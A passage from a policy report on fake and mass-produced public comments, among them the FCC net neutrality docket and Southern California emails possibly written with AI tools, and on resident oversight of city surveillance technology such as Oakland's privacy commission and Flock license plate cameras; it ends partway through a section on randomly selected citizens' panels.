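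### Real campaigns, hidden sponsors and false names

Reporters and officials use "fake" for several kinds of comment. Form letters from mass comment campaigns are repetitive, but real people chose to send them.

*Astroturfing* is an organized effort disguised as spontaneous public opinion. Some campaigns hide their sponsor. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil lobby, collected petition signatures through groups it funded. The signers may all have been real, but an official reading the petition might not have known who had paid for it. Other campaigns invent names or use real people's names without permission, so their comments are not evidence of what anyone thinks.

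AI complicates this only a little. A claimant who asks a chatbot to help with a letter has not faked anything, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in about 2023 that such tools could help people who lack the time or confidence to comment. A company can produce millions of false comments without AI by copying names from a marketing list. To judge a comment, an official needs to know whether the named person agreed to it and who organized it, and the text alone rarely shows either.

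### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The biggest known case is the 2017 net neutrality docket. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had proposed to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The docket drew more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

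| Who sent the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors for Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown senders, often with foreign mailing addresses | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America's members include AT&T, Comcast and the main telecom trade associations. It spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 49 cents per fake comment. In the invented fraud-software example, a short honest letter took $25 worth of a claimant's time. At 49 cents each, a sponsor could buy about 50 fake letters for that amount.

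The money went to *lead generators*, companies that collect the contact details of possible customers. They were supposed to use prizes to persuade real people to comment, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Instead, they copied names and addresses they already had and told their client that these people had agreed to comment. One used personal data that had been stolen and posted online. Half a million fake letters also went to Congress.

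The Attorney General's office found that the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. But it found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law.

The contractors Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million in penalties and disgorgement (the surrender of money made from wrongdoing), according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three more lead generators agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023). The total of about $5 million is more than the industry group spent, so the penalties may well deter lead generators, but they do much less to deter a sponsor that hires a contractor and asks few questions.

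About 9.3 million fake comments supported the existing rules and about 8.5 million supported repeal, but the FCC went ahead with the repeal. It had proposed the repeal itself, so this outcome doesn't show whether fake comments can change a decision. Internal documents suggest that the industry's campaign had the more modest aim of making the repeal seem popular and giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". The industry's intent and actions are clear under Carpenter's test for capture, but there is no evidence that the campaign changed the FCC's decision.

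The same docket can contain both fake comments and comments from genuine campaigns. Techdirt cites *Wall Street Journal* reports of false comments on the payday-loan rule. Axcess Financial's shop staff had collected comments from customers on the same rule. The newspaper also found false comments opposing a Labor Department rule on retirement advice.

### The 401(k) rule

The Labor Department received suspicious comments again in 2026, this time in favor of a proposal. In March it proposed to protect employers from some legal risk if they add private equity and similar assets to 401(k) plans, which are workplace retirement accounts. Employers would have to consider six factors, including fees and how easily savers could withdraw their money. Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026) reported about 40,000 comments in early June, before anyone had publicly questioned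 them.

Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's August analysis of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a 401(k) rule. The comments followed five templates word for word and had no signatures or personal details. The more than 30,000 comments opposing the rule gave a name, city, state or email address.

Bloomberg's reporters tried to contact dozens of the people listed as senders of the supportive comments. In five cases, people said that they or their relatives had not sent the comments. Some of the named senders had died. The reporters also asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade associations and advocacy groups that backed the rule, and none said they knew who had organized the letters.

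This evidence doesn't fully support Raw Story's headline. Five denials prove that someone misused names, but not whether this happened in a hundred cases or in all 12,000. Identical wording doesn't show how many were false either, because real supporters also send form letters. Reporters checked names on only one side, so the other side may also have had some false ones.

The fake comments may have had little effect on the part of the docket that the department must answer in detail. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted the comments of 500 words or more in *DOL 401k Rule Comment Analysis* (2026) and found 121 in favor of the rule and 101 against. Opponents wrote about 45% of these long comments, compared with about 70% of all comments. Many of the long supportive comments came from businesses with a stake in the rule, such as asset managers and companies that administer 401(k) plans.

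The final rule reached the White House for review on November 5, as HedgeCo.Net reported in *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026). The department had not released the text by then, so outsiders could not see what it had changed.

### Emails about gas heaters

A campaign in Southern California is the best candidate for a case where fake comments changed a decision. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people. In 2025, it considered rules that would have pushed manufacturers to sell more electric heat pumps and fewer gas heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. In June, its board rejected the rules seven to five.

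Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had organized the emails through a company called CiviClick. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. Klink later said that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference".

That claim deserves some doubt because Klink made it in a sponsored article, where he had reason to make the campaign sound effective. The board may also have listened to mayors and other local officials, whom the gas utility and its allies had encouraged to oppose the rules. But two members changing their votes would have reversed the result.

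It is also unclear how many of the emails were false. Staff found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People whose names had been misused might also have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they took the inquiry for another scam.

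Nobody has confirmed that AI wrote the emails. The original *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which Government Technology reprinted, attributed them to an AI-powered platform. CiviClick advertises itself as AI-powered and offers clients AI that personalizes messages, but its chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. In June 2026, the American Planning Association's Planning Magazine reported only that an AI platform "may have helped" to generate the emails. An adviser at the Sierra Club doubts the company's denial and wants a formal investigation.

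Ten people also told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent the emails that Bay Area air regulators received under their names. Speak4, the firm behind that campaign, also advertises AI tools, but again it is uncertain whether it used them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages. CiviClick had also worked on that campaign.

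### False names in Ohio

Ohio has received false public comments on both gas and solar power. In 2023, while a state commission was deciding whether to allow fracking under state parks, news organizations reported that as many as 150 letters of support carried the names of people who denied writing them. The Springfield News-Sun reported that the commission had no power to investigate, so it referred the matter to the state's attorney general.

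He later closed the investigation. Save Ohio Parks, a group that opposed the drilling, describes his findings in an opinion article in News From The States. According to the article, the Consumer Energy Alliance, an advocacy group that supported the drilling, collected personal details from 1,100 Ohioans and used them in comments without their knowledge. Some of the people Save Ohio Parks contacted spoke no English, and some were children. Two confirmed that they had sent their comments.

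The 2026 case concerned Crossroads Solar, a project that would have combined solar panels with sheep grazing in Morrow County. The developer's vice president, Doug Herling, reviewed the public comments and found at least 34 in which opponents seemed to have given false names or lied about living in the county, according to WYSU (2026). The developer wanted to discredit its opponents, but a review by Canary Media, a clean-energy news outlet, also found dozens of apparently false names or addresses. No sponsor seems to be known, so the comments may be the work of a few determined residents.

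The Ohio Power Siting Board denied the permit in March 2026, citing "consistent and substantial opposition" from local governments and residents. *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* (Kowalski) reports that the board acknowledged the suspicious comments but said opposition was substantial without them. After removing duplicates, anonymous comments and those it could not verify, the developer calculated that nearly half of the remaining comments from nearby towns supported the project.

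The false comments probably did not decide this case. The board's staff first recommended approval because one of the affected townships was neutral. Then a trustee there changed his mind, the township voted two to one against the project, and the staff reversed its recommendation. Kowalski also reports that the board did not check whether the local governments' objections rested on misinformation about matters such as fires and contaminated water, a problem that removing every fake letter would not have fixed.

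### The comment count on Regulations.gov

A docket's total can be wrong even if nobody fakes a comment. A flaw on Regulations.gov let a commenter add any number of people to the total. It came from a question that made sense for petitions with thousands of signatures.

False entries may not explain the whole gap between the 164,000 posted comments on the federal grant rules and the 500,000 reported in the news. Some of the gap could come from real signatures submitted in a bundle or from comments the agency hadn't posted. Marcum and Haddad explained the flaw in July 2026. The General Services Administration removed the question on September 4 and relabeled the total on September 10.

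Marcum and Haddad then looked for earlier misuse. They took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025 and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. The two numbers matched closely for most rules, but not for a few.

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Mostly the flaw, though nobody has shown who entered the numbers |
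| Bureau of Land Management test | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's own test |
| Repairs to one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably the flaw |
| Paying copyright royalties online | 91,510 | 0 | Probably the flaw |
| Waters of the United States, 2026 | 121,798 | 2,095 | EPA posts one sample letter per campaign |

The last docket stayed open after the fix, so its gap is probably not an error. EPA posted 47 records that each represented a mass comment campaign, so neither column gives the number of people who commented. The General Services Administration has not corrected the older totals, so a reporter or researcher who copies one today could repeat the error.

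### Whether readers can recognize machine-written comments

In 2020, researchers tested how state legislators respond to emails written by AI. They sent roughly 35,000 emails on six policy issues to more than 7,000 legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then one of the most advanced language models, wrote the rest. The researchers compared reply rates because they expected that offices would not answer emails they suspected came from a bot. The Brennan Center reports that the difference in reply rates was too small to detect on three issues. On the other three, legislators replied to the AI's emails less often, but only by 2% on average.

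Reply rates measure only indirectly whether legislators were fooled, because an office may send everyone a standard acknowledgment, including people it suspects of being bots. The rates do show that offices treated the two kinds of email almost alike. Each legislator also received only a few messages, whereas the air district's staff had 20,000 and could notice that several came from the same address. Officials reviewing a docket may therefore be more likely to spot a false campaign than a single false letter.

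Language models have improved greatly in the six years since the experiment. Some legislators said that inconsistencies in the writing had made them suspicious. GPT-3 had trouble making a consistent conservative case on gun control, for example, and the Brennan Center noted that GPT-4 had fewer such problems. A repeat of the experiment with a current model would probably find an even smaller gap in reply rates. Detection software has not been reliable either. OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI-written text in July 2023 because it was not accurate enough.

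AI-written text would also weaken the method that exposed earlier campaigns. Investigators noticed the false net neutrality comments because hundreds of thousands of them were so similar. If a campaign words every letter differently, a search like Judge-Lord's for shared phrases will miss it, and researchers will count the campaign as thousands of separate individuals. The senders of the 401(k) letters, by contrast, used only five templates.

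### The effects of false volume where comments are not votes

Fake comments should have little effect on federal rules, because agencies must answer significant points however many people make them. Balla and colleagues found essentially no connection between the size of a real campaign and whether EPA did what the campaigners asked, and a fake campaign is unlikely to do better. But fake comments can still do harm, particularly in the small and local reviews that most government AI would get.

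Staff have to spend time on these comments. If the air district's staff had taken 30 seconds to read each of the 20,000 emails, they would have needed 167 hours, or about four weeks of work for one person. Software can cut the time by grouping identical letters, but it will do less well with letters that an AI has varied. Checking who wrote them takes even longer. At the air district's response rate, staff would have to contact over 3,400 people to get 100 answers.

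Comments that make detailed arguments may be a bigger burden. Regulators give technical comments the most weight, so anyone who wants to influence an agency has more reason to use AI for legal and technical objections than for form letters. An agency can't safely ignore a valid objection just because it doubts the sender's name, so each one takes staff time, and small groups must read them all too. Submitting many such objections would be an easy way to bring about the information capture Wagner described. None of the cases above involved this tactic, so it remains a prediction.

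Inflated totals also mislead people who never open the docket. A headline about 500,000 comments gives readers the impression that the public cares a great deal about a rule, and legislators may respond to that impression. Corrections usually come late. Bloomberg's analysis of the 401(k) comments, for example, appeared ten weeks after Axios reported the total.

A large number of comments can also help officials defend a decision, as the broadband industry hoped it would in 2017. A city that had already chosen a policing tool could cite 2,000 supportive emails when critics objected. A study comparing drafts with final versions would find no influence, because the emails would not have changed the decision, but they would make it easier for the city to refuse to reconsider.

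The danger is greater when a board or council decides and treats public opinion as a reason in itself. The Ohio siting board counted local opposition against the solar project, and California's air district board had rarely seen so many emails. City councils that approve surveillance technology are similar because they don't have to answer each argument and their members may want to know what voters think. A vendor or police union with a contract at stake could gain more from false letters to a council than from the same letters to a federal agency.

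Once fake comments are exposed, officials may begin to doubt genuine ones. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes advocates' concern that regulators have done little about false comments and that more will follow. In a review of fraud software, this loss of trust would probably hurt claimants most. If a legal-aid office gave 300 wrongly accused people a template, their letters would be short, alike and without technical detail, much like the suspicious letters in the 401(k) docket. The vendor could ask the state to disregard them, and most of the claimants might not answer when an unfamiliar official called to check.

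## Case reports from cities that let residents review government technology

When a city appoints residents to review its technology, it knows who they are, so nobody can add votes by inventing names. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, which dates from 2016, was the first such body in the United States. It has reviewed license plate readers, gunshot sensors and software that searches police records.

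Oakland's privacy commission grew out of a campaign against a 2013 plan to turn a security center for the city's port into a citywide hub for cameras, license plate readers and gunshot sensors. Greenblatt (2020), in *What Cities Can Learn from the Nation's Only Privacy Commission*, recounts that Brian Hofer had never set foot in City Hall before he joined the campaign. In 2014 the council limited the center to the port and called for a committee of residents to write the center's privacy rules. That committee, which included Hofer, proposed a permanent commission, and the council narrowly agreed. Hofer chaired the commission until 2025.

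### How Oakland chooses its commissioners

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's February *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) includes the commission's bylaws. The mayor appoints nine unpaid members, and at least five council members must vote to confirm each one. Council members can recommend candidates. At least six commissioners must live in Oakland, and none may hold elected office. Commissioners may serve up to three consecutive three-year terms.

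Every member must have shown an interest in privacy rights through work, civic participation or political advocacy. The city also tries to include at least one person, and no more than two, from each of five backgrounds:

- lawyers, scholars or activists with expertise in privacy or civil rights
- current or former police who have worked with surveillance equipment
- auditors or accountants
- specialists in hardware, software or encryption security
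- members of groups that work for open government

Commission members can't work for, make policy for or have a financial interest in an organization that sells surveillance equipment or profits from the commission's decisions. They also can't vote on services that they or an organization they represent would provide, or on anything that would directly benefit them or their immediate family financially. These rules treat financial interests as conflicts but not commitment to a cause, so the director of a privacy group can vote on a tool that the group campaigns against.

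### From impact report to council vote

The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the path that a new surveillance technology must follow.

1. Before city staff apply for funding or ask companies for proposals, they notify the commission's chair, who puts the matter on the next agenda.
2. Staff write an impact report, which explains how the technology works, what it costs, how it may affect civil liberties, which alternatives they considered and how it has performed elsewhere. They also write a use policy, with binding rules on who may see the data and how long the city keeps it.
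3. The commission advises the council to adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it gives no advice within 90 days, staff can go to the council without it.
4. The council holds a public hearing. It can approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil liberties will be safe, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
5. Staff report every year on how they used the technology, whom they shared data with, complaints and costs. The commission then advises the council to continue, change or end the use.

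City staff write the first draft, the commission proposes edits, and only the council can refuse approval. The ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's advice, but not to answer each point as a federal agency would. Anyone can also sue the city for breaking the ordinance or a use policy, and the city must pay the legal fees of those who win.

### Decisions the commission changed

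The commission's early work had clear results. Since 2006, Oakland police had used cell-site simulators, which imitate cellphone towers to locate phones, but they first explained the devices in public at a commission meeting in 2016. According to The Oaklandside (2021), the commission then drafted a policy that requires warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also investigated the police department's help with a 2017 immigration raid and found a little-known agreement with federal immigration authorities. The council later ended the agreement. Oakland banned city use of face recognition in 2019 and later banned predictive policing software.

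Most of its changes have been narrower. When the public works department wanted cameras to catch people dumping trash, the commission recommended approval but limited how long the city could keep the data and who could see it. Members then asked what would happen if a camera recorded a murder, and the city drew up a list of violent crimes for which public works must give footage to the police (Wray, 2022, *Cities turn to privacy boards to rebuild trust*).

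The commission rarely said no. In its first four years, Greenblatt reports, its members cast one "no" vote and abstained three times, and all other votes were unanimous. A city official told Wray in 2022 that the commission had approved almost every technology with conditions, and Hofer said the council had overruled it only once, on a minor data-sharing point.

This record may mean that the conditions were sensible enough for the police and the council to accept, or that the commissioners avoided recommendations they expected to be rejected. Hofer once promised to resign as chair if he ever had to send the council a 5–4 vote, which probably encouraged compromise.

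### The license plate cameras

License plate readers have caused the worst disputes. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and alerts officers when one is on a list of wanted vehicles. In 2019, sheriff's deputies from a neighboring county stopped Hofer and his brother at gunpoint because a camera had wrongly identified their rental car as stolen.

That year Hofer asked Oakland police for records of how they used their readers. The department told him to file a public records request, although he chaired the commission that was supposed to review the technology. The Oaklandside reports that some of the records he eventually received showed that the FBI had open access to the scans. The department was also keeping the scans for two years, but its policy set a limit of six months. It had completed no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018.

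In February 2021, the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee told the police to supply the missing documents instead, and Hofer sued the city that September. In 2022, he said the council had overruled the commission only once. He apparently wasn't counting this case, perhaps because the full council never voted on it.

In July 2024 the council approved a new policy, and the police switched to cameras from Flock Safety, which sells them to police departments nationwide. According to the police department's annual report, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June 2026, Flock helped choose the 290 camera locations by analyzing crime maps. The cameras read plates 639 million times in 2025. The police also disclosed that they had switched off alerts for stolen cars and plates because they didn't have enough officers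 to respond, which residents might never have learned without the ordinance.

In 2025 the Oakland police proposed a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock that would add about 40 cameras that can pan and zoom, and let the police connect to private cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, and a council committee split 2–2 in November. In December the full council approved the contract 7–1 after four hours of discussion (KTVU, *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*). This is the clearest case of the council overriding the commission on an important question.

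Organized interests worked on both sides. The ACLU of Northern California's open letter *Shut Down Flock Safety’s Mass Surveillance Network* (2025) urged the council to reject the policy and the contract. The Stop Flock Coalition's *Tell City Council* claimed more than 5,000 letters to the mayor and council. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) credited the local branch of the NAACP, the Chinatown Chamber of Commerce, and the Bay Area Council, which represents more than 370 large employers. Flock had good reason to present its support as broad, and its account doesn't explain whether the company helped organize it.

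The commission's opposition may still have had some effect. According to a summary by Particle News, the council banned sharing the data with immigration authorities, required two approvals for any new sharing, and ordered quarterly independent audits. The police wrote a stricter data-sharing agreement in April 2026 to reflect the council's restrictions. Advocates and council members had raised similar concerns, so it is unclear how much the commission contributed to these changes.

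The city had also not signed the contract by August 2026, a local reporter writes in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026). The existing cameras kept running, perhaps under an older arrangement with the state highway patrol, but the new ones had not arrived. The reporter didn't know the reason for the delay, though one theory is that the city was waiting for the result of a lawsuit. A study that looked only at the December vote would have recorded a complete win for Flock and the police.

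The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission then voted 5–0 on June 4 that the existing cameras' benefits outweighed their costs and that civil liberties were safe, according to draft minutes in its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July 2026. The October vote was on a different question, because it concerned a larger system and a new contract. Four of the five members had already been on the commission the previous November, so turnover probably doesn't fully explain the different result either.

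### Reviews in other cities

San Diego's council took a year to follow its privacy board's advice. In November 2025 the board reviewed the police department's annual report on license plate readers. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026), all seven members took part and, after amending their own report, unanimously advised the council to stop using the technology, but the cameras stayed on. In October 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that another council member had turned against the contract. A committee then voted against the cameras, and on November 16 the council voted 7–0 to drop Flock.

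The board's advice may have helped, but San Diego was already wary of police cameras. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by the advocacy group PANA, traces the dispute to a $30 million plan from about 2016 to put cameras in streetlights. The city abandoned that plan after protests. Flock was also losing customers elsewhere. Oakland North (2025) cites an NBC count of eight cities that had paused or canceled contracts in a few months of 2025. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) describes more Bay Area cities doing the same a year later.

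San Jose's digital privacy task force included academics, technologists and civil rights representatives. Wray reports that five members left between 2018 and 2022 and that their stated reasons included infrequent meetings and too little consultation about license plate readers.

New York City's task force covered automated decision systems in general, not only surveillance. A 2018 city law created it to recommend how the city should review these systems, and its members included city officials, academics and advocates. Some members complained that the city never gave them a list of the systems it used. The task force's November 2019 report contained general recommendations rather than judgments on particular tools.

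The closest real case to the invented fraud software is Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications for extra scrutiny. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of it in 2025. The city presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council objected, but the city went ahead with a live trial in 2023. It dropped the model later that year after the trial showed that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

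| City | Who reviewed | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Residents with an interest in privacy | City council | Approved a larger camera system against the commission's advice |
| San Diego | Volunteer board | City council | Dropped the cameras a year after the board advised it |
| San Jose | Academics, technologists and civil rights representatives | City government | Five members left |
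| New York | Officials, academics and advocates | City government | General recommendations |
| Amsterdam | Welfare recipients and advocates | City government | Held a trial despite objections, then dropped the model |

None of these bodies could veto a system. Amsterdam continued its project despite the residents' objections and ended it because of later test results, though the residents may have made the city look harder for bias. The Amsterdam case also shows that people affected by welfare software will take part in review if the city gives them a standing seat, which an open docket wouldn't.

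### Whether privacy advocates captured the commission

Critics could say that Oakland's commission excludes vendors but still favors an organized interest, civil liberties groups, and the membership rules give them some support. *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission* (DeVries, 2015), the staff report that proposed the commission, lists the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Lawyers Guild as examples of groups whose representatives could fill a seat. The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit*, a model law for other cities, has almost the same membership rule, including the ban on vendors. Hofer ran Secure Justice, a nonprofit that campaigns on surveillance, while he chaired the commission.

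The commission also wrote the law that gave it most of its power. It spent 18 months developing the ordinance before the council passed it unanimously, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018). When the Stop Flock Coalition described the commission's 2025 vote, it wrote "We rejected Flock", as if the coalition and the commission were the same.

The commission's makeup builds in participation bias. It has seats for privacy advocates and police, but no member has to represent people who have been robbed or shot at. Flock made this point by citing police figures showing that Latino residents were the victims in 55% of robberies reported in 2025. The company chose the figure to help sell its cameras, but these residents do have a stake in whether the cameras work.

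The evidence that advocates controlled the decisions is much weaker. The commission approved almost everything, and its members have included a Facebook manager, a former chief technology officer of San Francisco and a retired police officer. The council overrode the commission on the biggest contract it opposed. Under Carpenter's test, critics would also have to show that the public was worse off, and no one seems to have measured whether Oakland's privacy rules made the city less safe.

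The 2018 ordinance is the most plausible example of capture, since advocates wanted it, helped write it and got a lasting change. But every council member who voted supported it, and the council can amend it at any time.

Defenders of the commission reply that its advocates act openly and can only advise. They are right about the openness, since the commission meets in public, its members' jobs are known, and it asks speakers to name any organization they represent. A vendor does none of this when it talks to the police during a sale.

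The second part leaves out the right to sue. Hofer sued in 2021 while he was chair, though as an individual and as director of Secure Justice, and Oakland North reports that he sued again in November 2025, after leaving the post. A group with lawyers can therefore pressure the city even after the council has rejected its advice. This power is still limited, because a judge decides whether the city broke its own rules.

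A commission can also become too friendly to the police. Hofer told Wray that officers know their life is "so much easier" if the commission endorses a proposal. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in the same article that political appointees might rubber-stamp what police want. At the June 2026 meeting, the commission voted 5–0 in favor on all seven technology items, and the draft minutes record no discussion of five of them, including the drones. The minutes may omit some discussion, and some of these tools may need little debate, but the votes fit Maass's worry better than the charge that activists run the commission.

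### Empty seats and missing facts

Oakland's larger problem is that its commission lacks people and information. The commission needs five members present to act. One of its nine seats was vacant in February 2025 and two were vacant by November, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025). The June 2026 agenda listed only five members, so a single absence would have prevented the commission from acting.

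The 90-day rule makes empty seats matter more. If the commission can't assemble five members, it can't give advice, and after 90 days a department can take its proposal to the council without that advice. An official could therefore avoid the commission's review by leaving its seats empty, although there is no evidence that anyone in Oakland has done this on purpose.

Recruiting members has long been hard, partly because they have traditionally come from small council districts. The work is unpaid and can take up to 15 hours a month. In July 2026, the mayor nominated two people who worked for the same company, one in a leadership role over the other. In a comment on the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission*, a resident asked the council to look for a wider range of candidates. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) for September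 listed six commissioners, and neither nominee was among them.

The commission has little help in checking what the police tell it. In 2015, city staff expected to spend 10 to 15 hours a month supporting it. The city attorney's office gives it legal advice, which became awkward when the commission's chair sued that office in 2021. Seattle had 18 people in its privacy program that year, including three who worked full time on its surveillance ordinance, but its chief privacy officer still called the work "a slog". Hofer has argued that no commission of this kind can work without an inspector general, because volunteers must accept the police department's figures at face value.

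The 2025 report on license plate readers supports what he said. According to the report, the police knew of no violations or potential violations of the use policy. Its list of agencies with access in 2025 also left out the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among police forces. Four weeks after the commission voted favorably, the police gave it a separate account of what the center had done.

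Between October 2024 and November 2025, the center searched Oakland's data 374 times, and 226 of those searches related to the federal firearms agency. The center had also let another intelligence network run searches through its account. The police decided that some of these searches broke a state law on sharing plate data and cut off the center's access in November 2025.

The department deserves credit for finding the problem in its own audit and acting on it. It may also have seen a difference between another agency breaking state law and its own officers breaking city policy. But commissioners who read only the section on violations in June would not have known that outsiders had misused the data. When they found out, they asked for more detail in the next annual report.

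Exemptions create another gap. The police can use an unapproved tool in an emergency or at an event with more than 10,000 people, as long as they stop afterward and report it. The ordinance also excludes police case-management systems and the "early warning" systems departments use to spot troubled officers. The commission doesn't choose vendors. When the police wanted to replace the search tool CrimeTracer with one from Peregrine in April 2026, the commission struck the request from the annual report and asked only that any new vendor follow the existing policy. An agency could buy AI features with its next records system and never submit an impact report.

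### Cities that volunteer for oversight

By 2022, more than 20 cities had voluntarily adopted versions of the ACLU's model surveillance law. Oakland had unusually strong reasons. The plan for the port center became public weeks after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government, and local activists were already organized over police violence. A city that adopts an ordinance under those conditions probably has residents who will read the reports and a council that fears those residents, so its results may be due more to the residents than to the ordinance.

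Comparing cities with and without such laws would not settle the matter, because a city without one produces far fewer records, and nobody would know how often its police shared data or which audits they had missed. Oakland's long list of broken rules exists partly because someone was checking. Most accounts also come from people who built the system, especially Hofer and DeVries, and reporters cover fights more than conditions that a department quietly accepted.

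Surveillance cameras are also an easier subject than most government AI because residents can see them. In San Diego, a 16-year-old came to a committee meeting wearing a Flock camera headpiece, according to PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026). Few people will protest that visibly over the score at which benefits software flags a claim. Oakland, with all its activists, could fill only five of nine commission seats in June 2026, so a city that set up a similar commission for benefits software might struggle to find any members.

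## Trials of randomly selected lay panels

A city that struggles to find volunteers for a commission can instead choose residents by lottery for a lay panel, also called a citizens' jury or citizens' assembly. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, counted 716 of these panels in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023.

A panel should have much less participation bias than an open docket, because the organizers recruit residents, pay them and give them time to learn. Organized interests may still try to influence the question, the witnesses or what officials do with the verdict.

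### Building a panel

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* sets out good practice based on almost 300 panels. A panel that follows it works roughly like this:

1. The organizers, who should be independent of the public body that wants the advice, send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people.
2. People who are willing to serve give details such as their age, sex, education and home region.
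3. A second lottery picks the panel from these volunteers so that it matches the population on those details.
4. Members meet for at least four full days. They receive pay or expenses, and often help with childcare.
5. They question witnesses with a range of views and can ask for more information.
6. With the help of facilitators, they discuss the evidence and write recommendations.
7. The public body responds publicly.

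The second lottery matters because few people accept the invitation, and those who do are unusual. Suppose a state sends 10,000 letters, and 30% of the people who get one have a university degree. If 5% of graduates and 1.5% of everyone else accept, graduates will make up 59% of the volunteers. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Letters | Volunteers | Seats in a plain draw of 40 | Seats in a matched draw of 40 |
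|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 3,000 | 150 | About 24 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 7,000 | 105 | About 16 | 28 |

To get the matched panel, the organizers must give each non-graduate volunteer a 27% chance of a seat and each graduate an 8% chance.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a panel that this Swiss university center held with the University of Geneva. The organizers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered to attend for four days. Graduates made up 49% of the volunteers, so an unweighted draw of 40 people would have picked about 20 graduates. Instead, a weighted draw and some replacements for people who couldn't come produced a panel with 15.

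Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, so a selection algorithm gives each acceptable panel a probability, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains. A random draw then picks the panel, which keeps the organizers from choosing the one they like best.

Matching corrects only for the traits that organizers measure. Suppose 1% of the people who get a letter are campaigners on the issue, and half of them accept, while 5% of everyone else accept. Campaigners would then be 9% of the volunteers and would hold nearly four of the 40 seats, even if the panel matched the population on age and education. Organizers can reduce this problem by also asking volunteers about their opinions and matching on those.

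A randomly selected panel can also leave out small groups entirely. In the invented fraud-software example, the state falsely accuses 1% of claimants. Even if the state drew all 40 panelists from claimants, there would be about a two-thirds chance that none of them had been falsely accused. Falsely accused claimants would then have to appear as witnesses for the panel to hear from them.

### Panels that have considered AI

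In February 2019, the UK's data-protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office) and a health research center sponsored two juries on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), one jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry. Each had 18 members, who sat for five days and received £500 plus £25 for expenses. The organizers recruited by advertising, mostly on a job website, rather than by lottery, and chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the census and national opinion on automated decisions.

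Jurors compared three types of system in four scenarios. The stroke and kidney scenarios were about the National Health Service, so they were examples of government AI. The criminal justice scenario involved judging whether an offender was likely to reoffend. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each type.

| Scenario | Less accurate than human experts, with a full explanation | As accurate as experts, with a partial explanation | More accurate than experts, with no explanation |
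|---|---|---|---|
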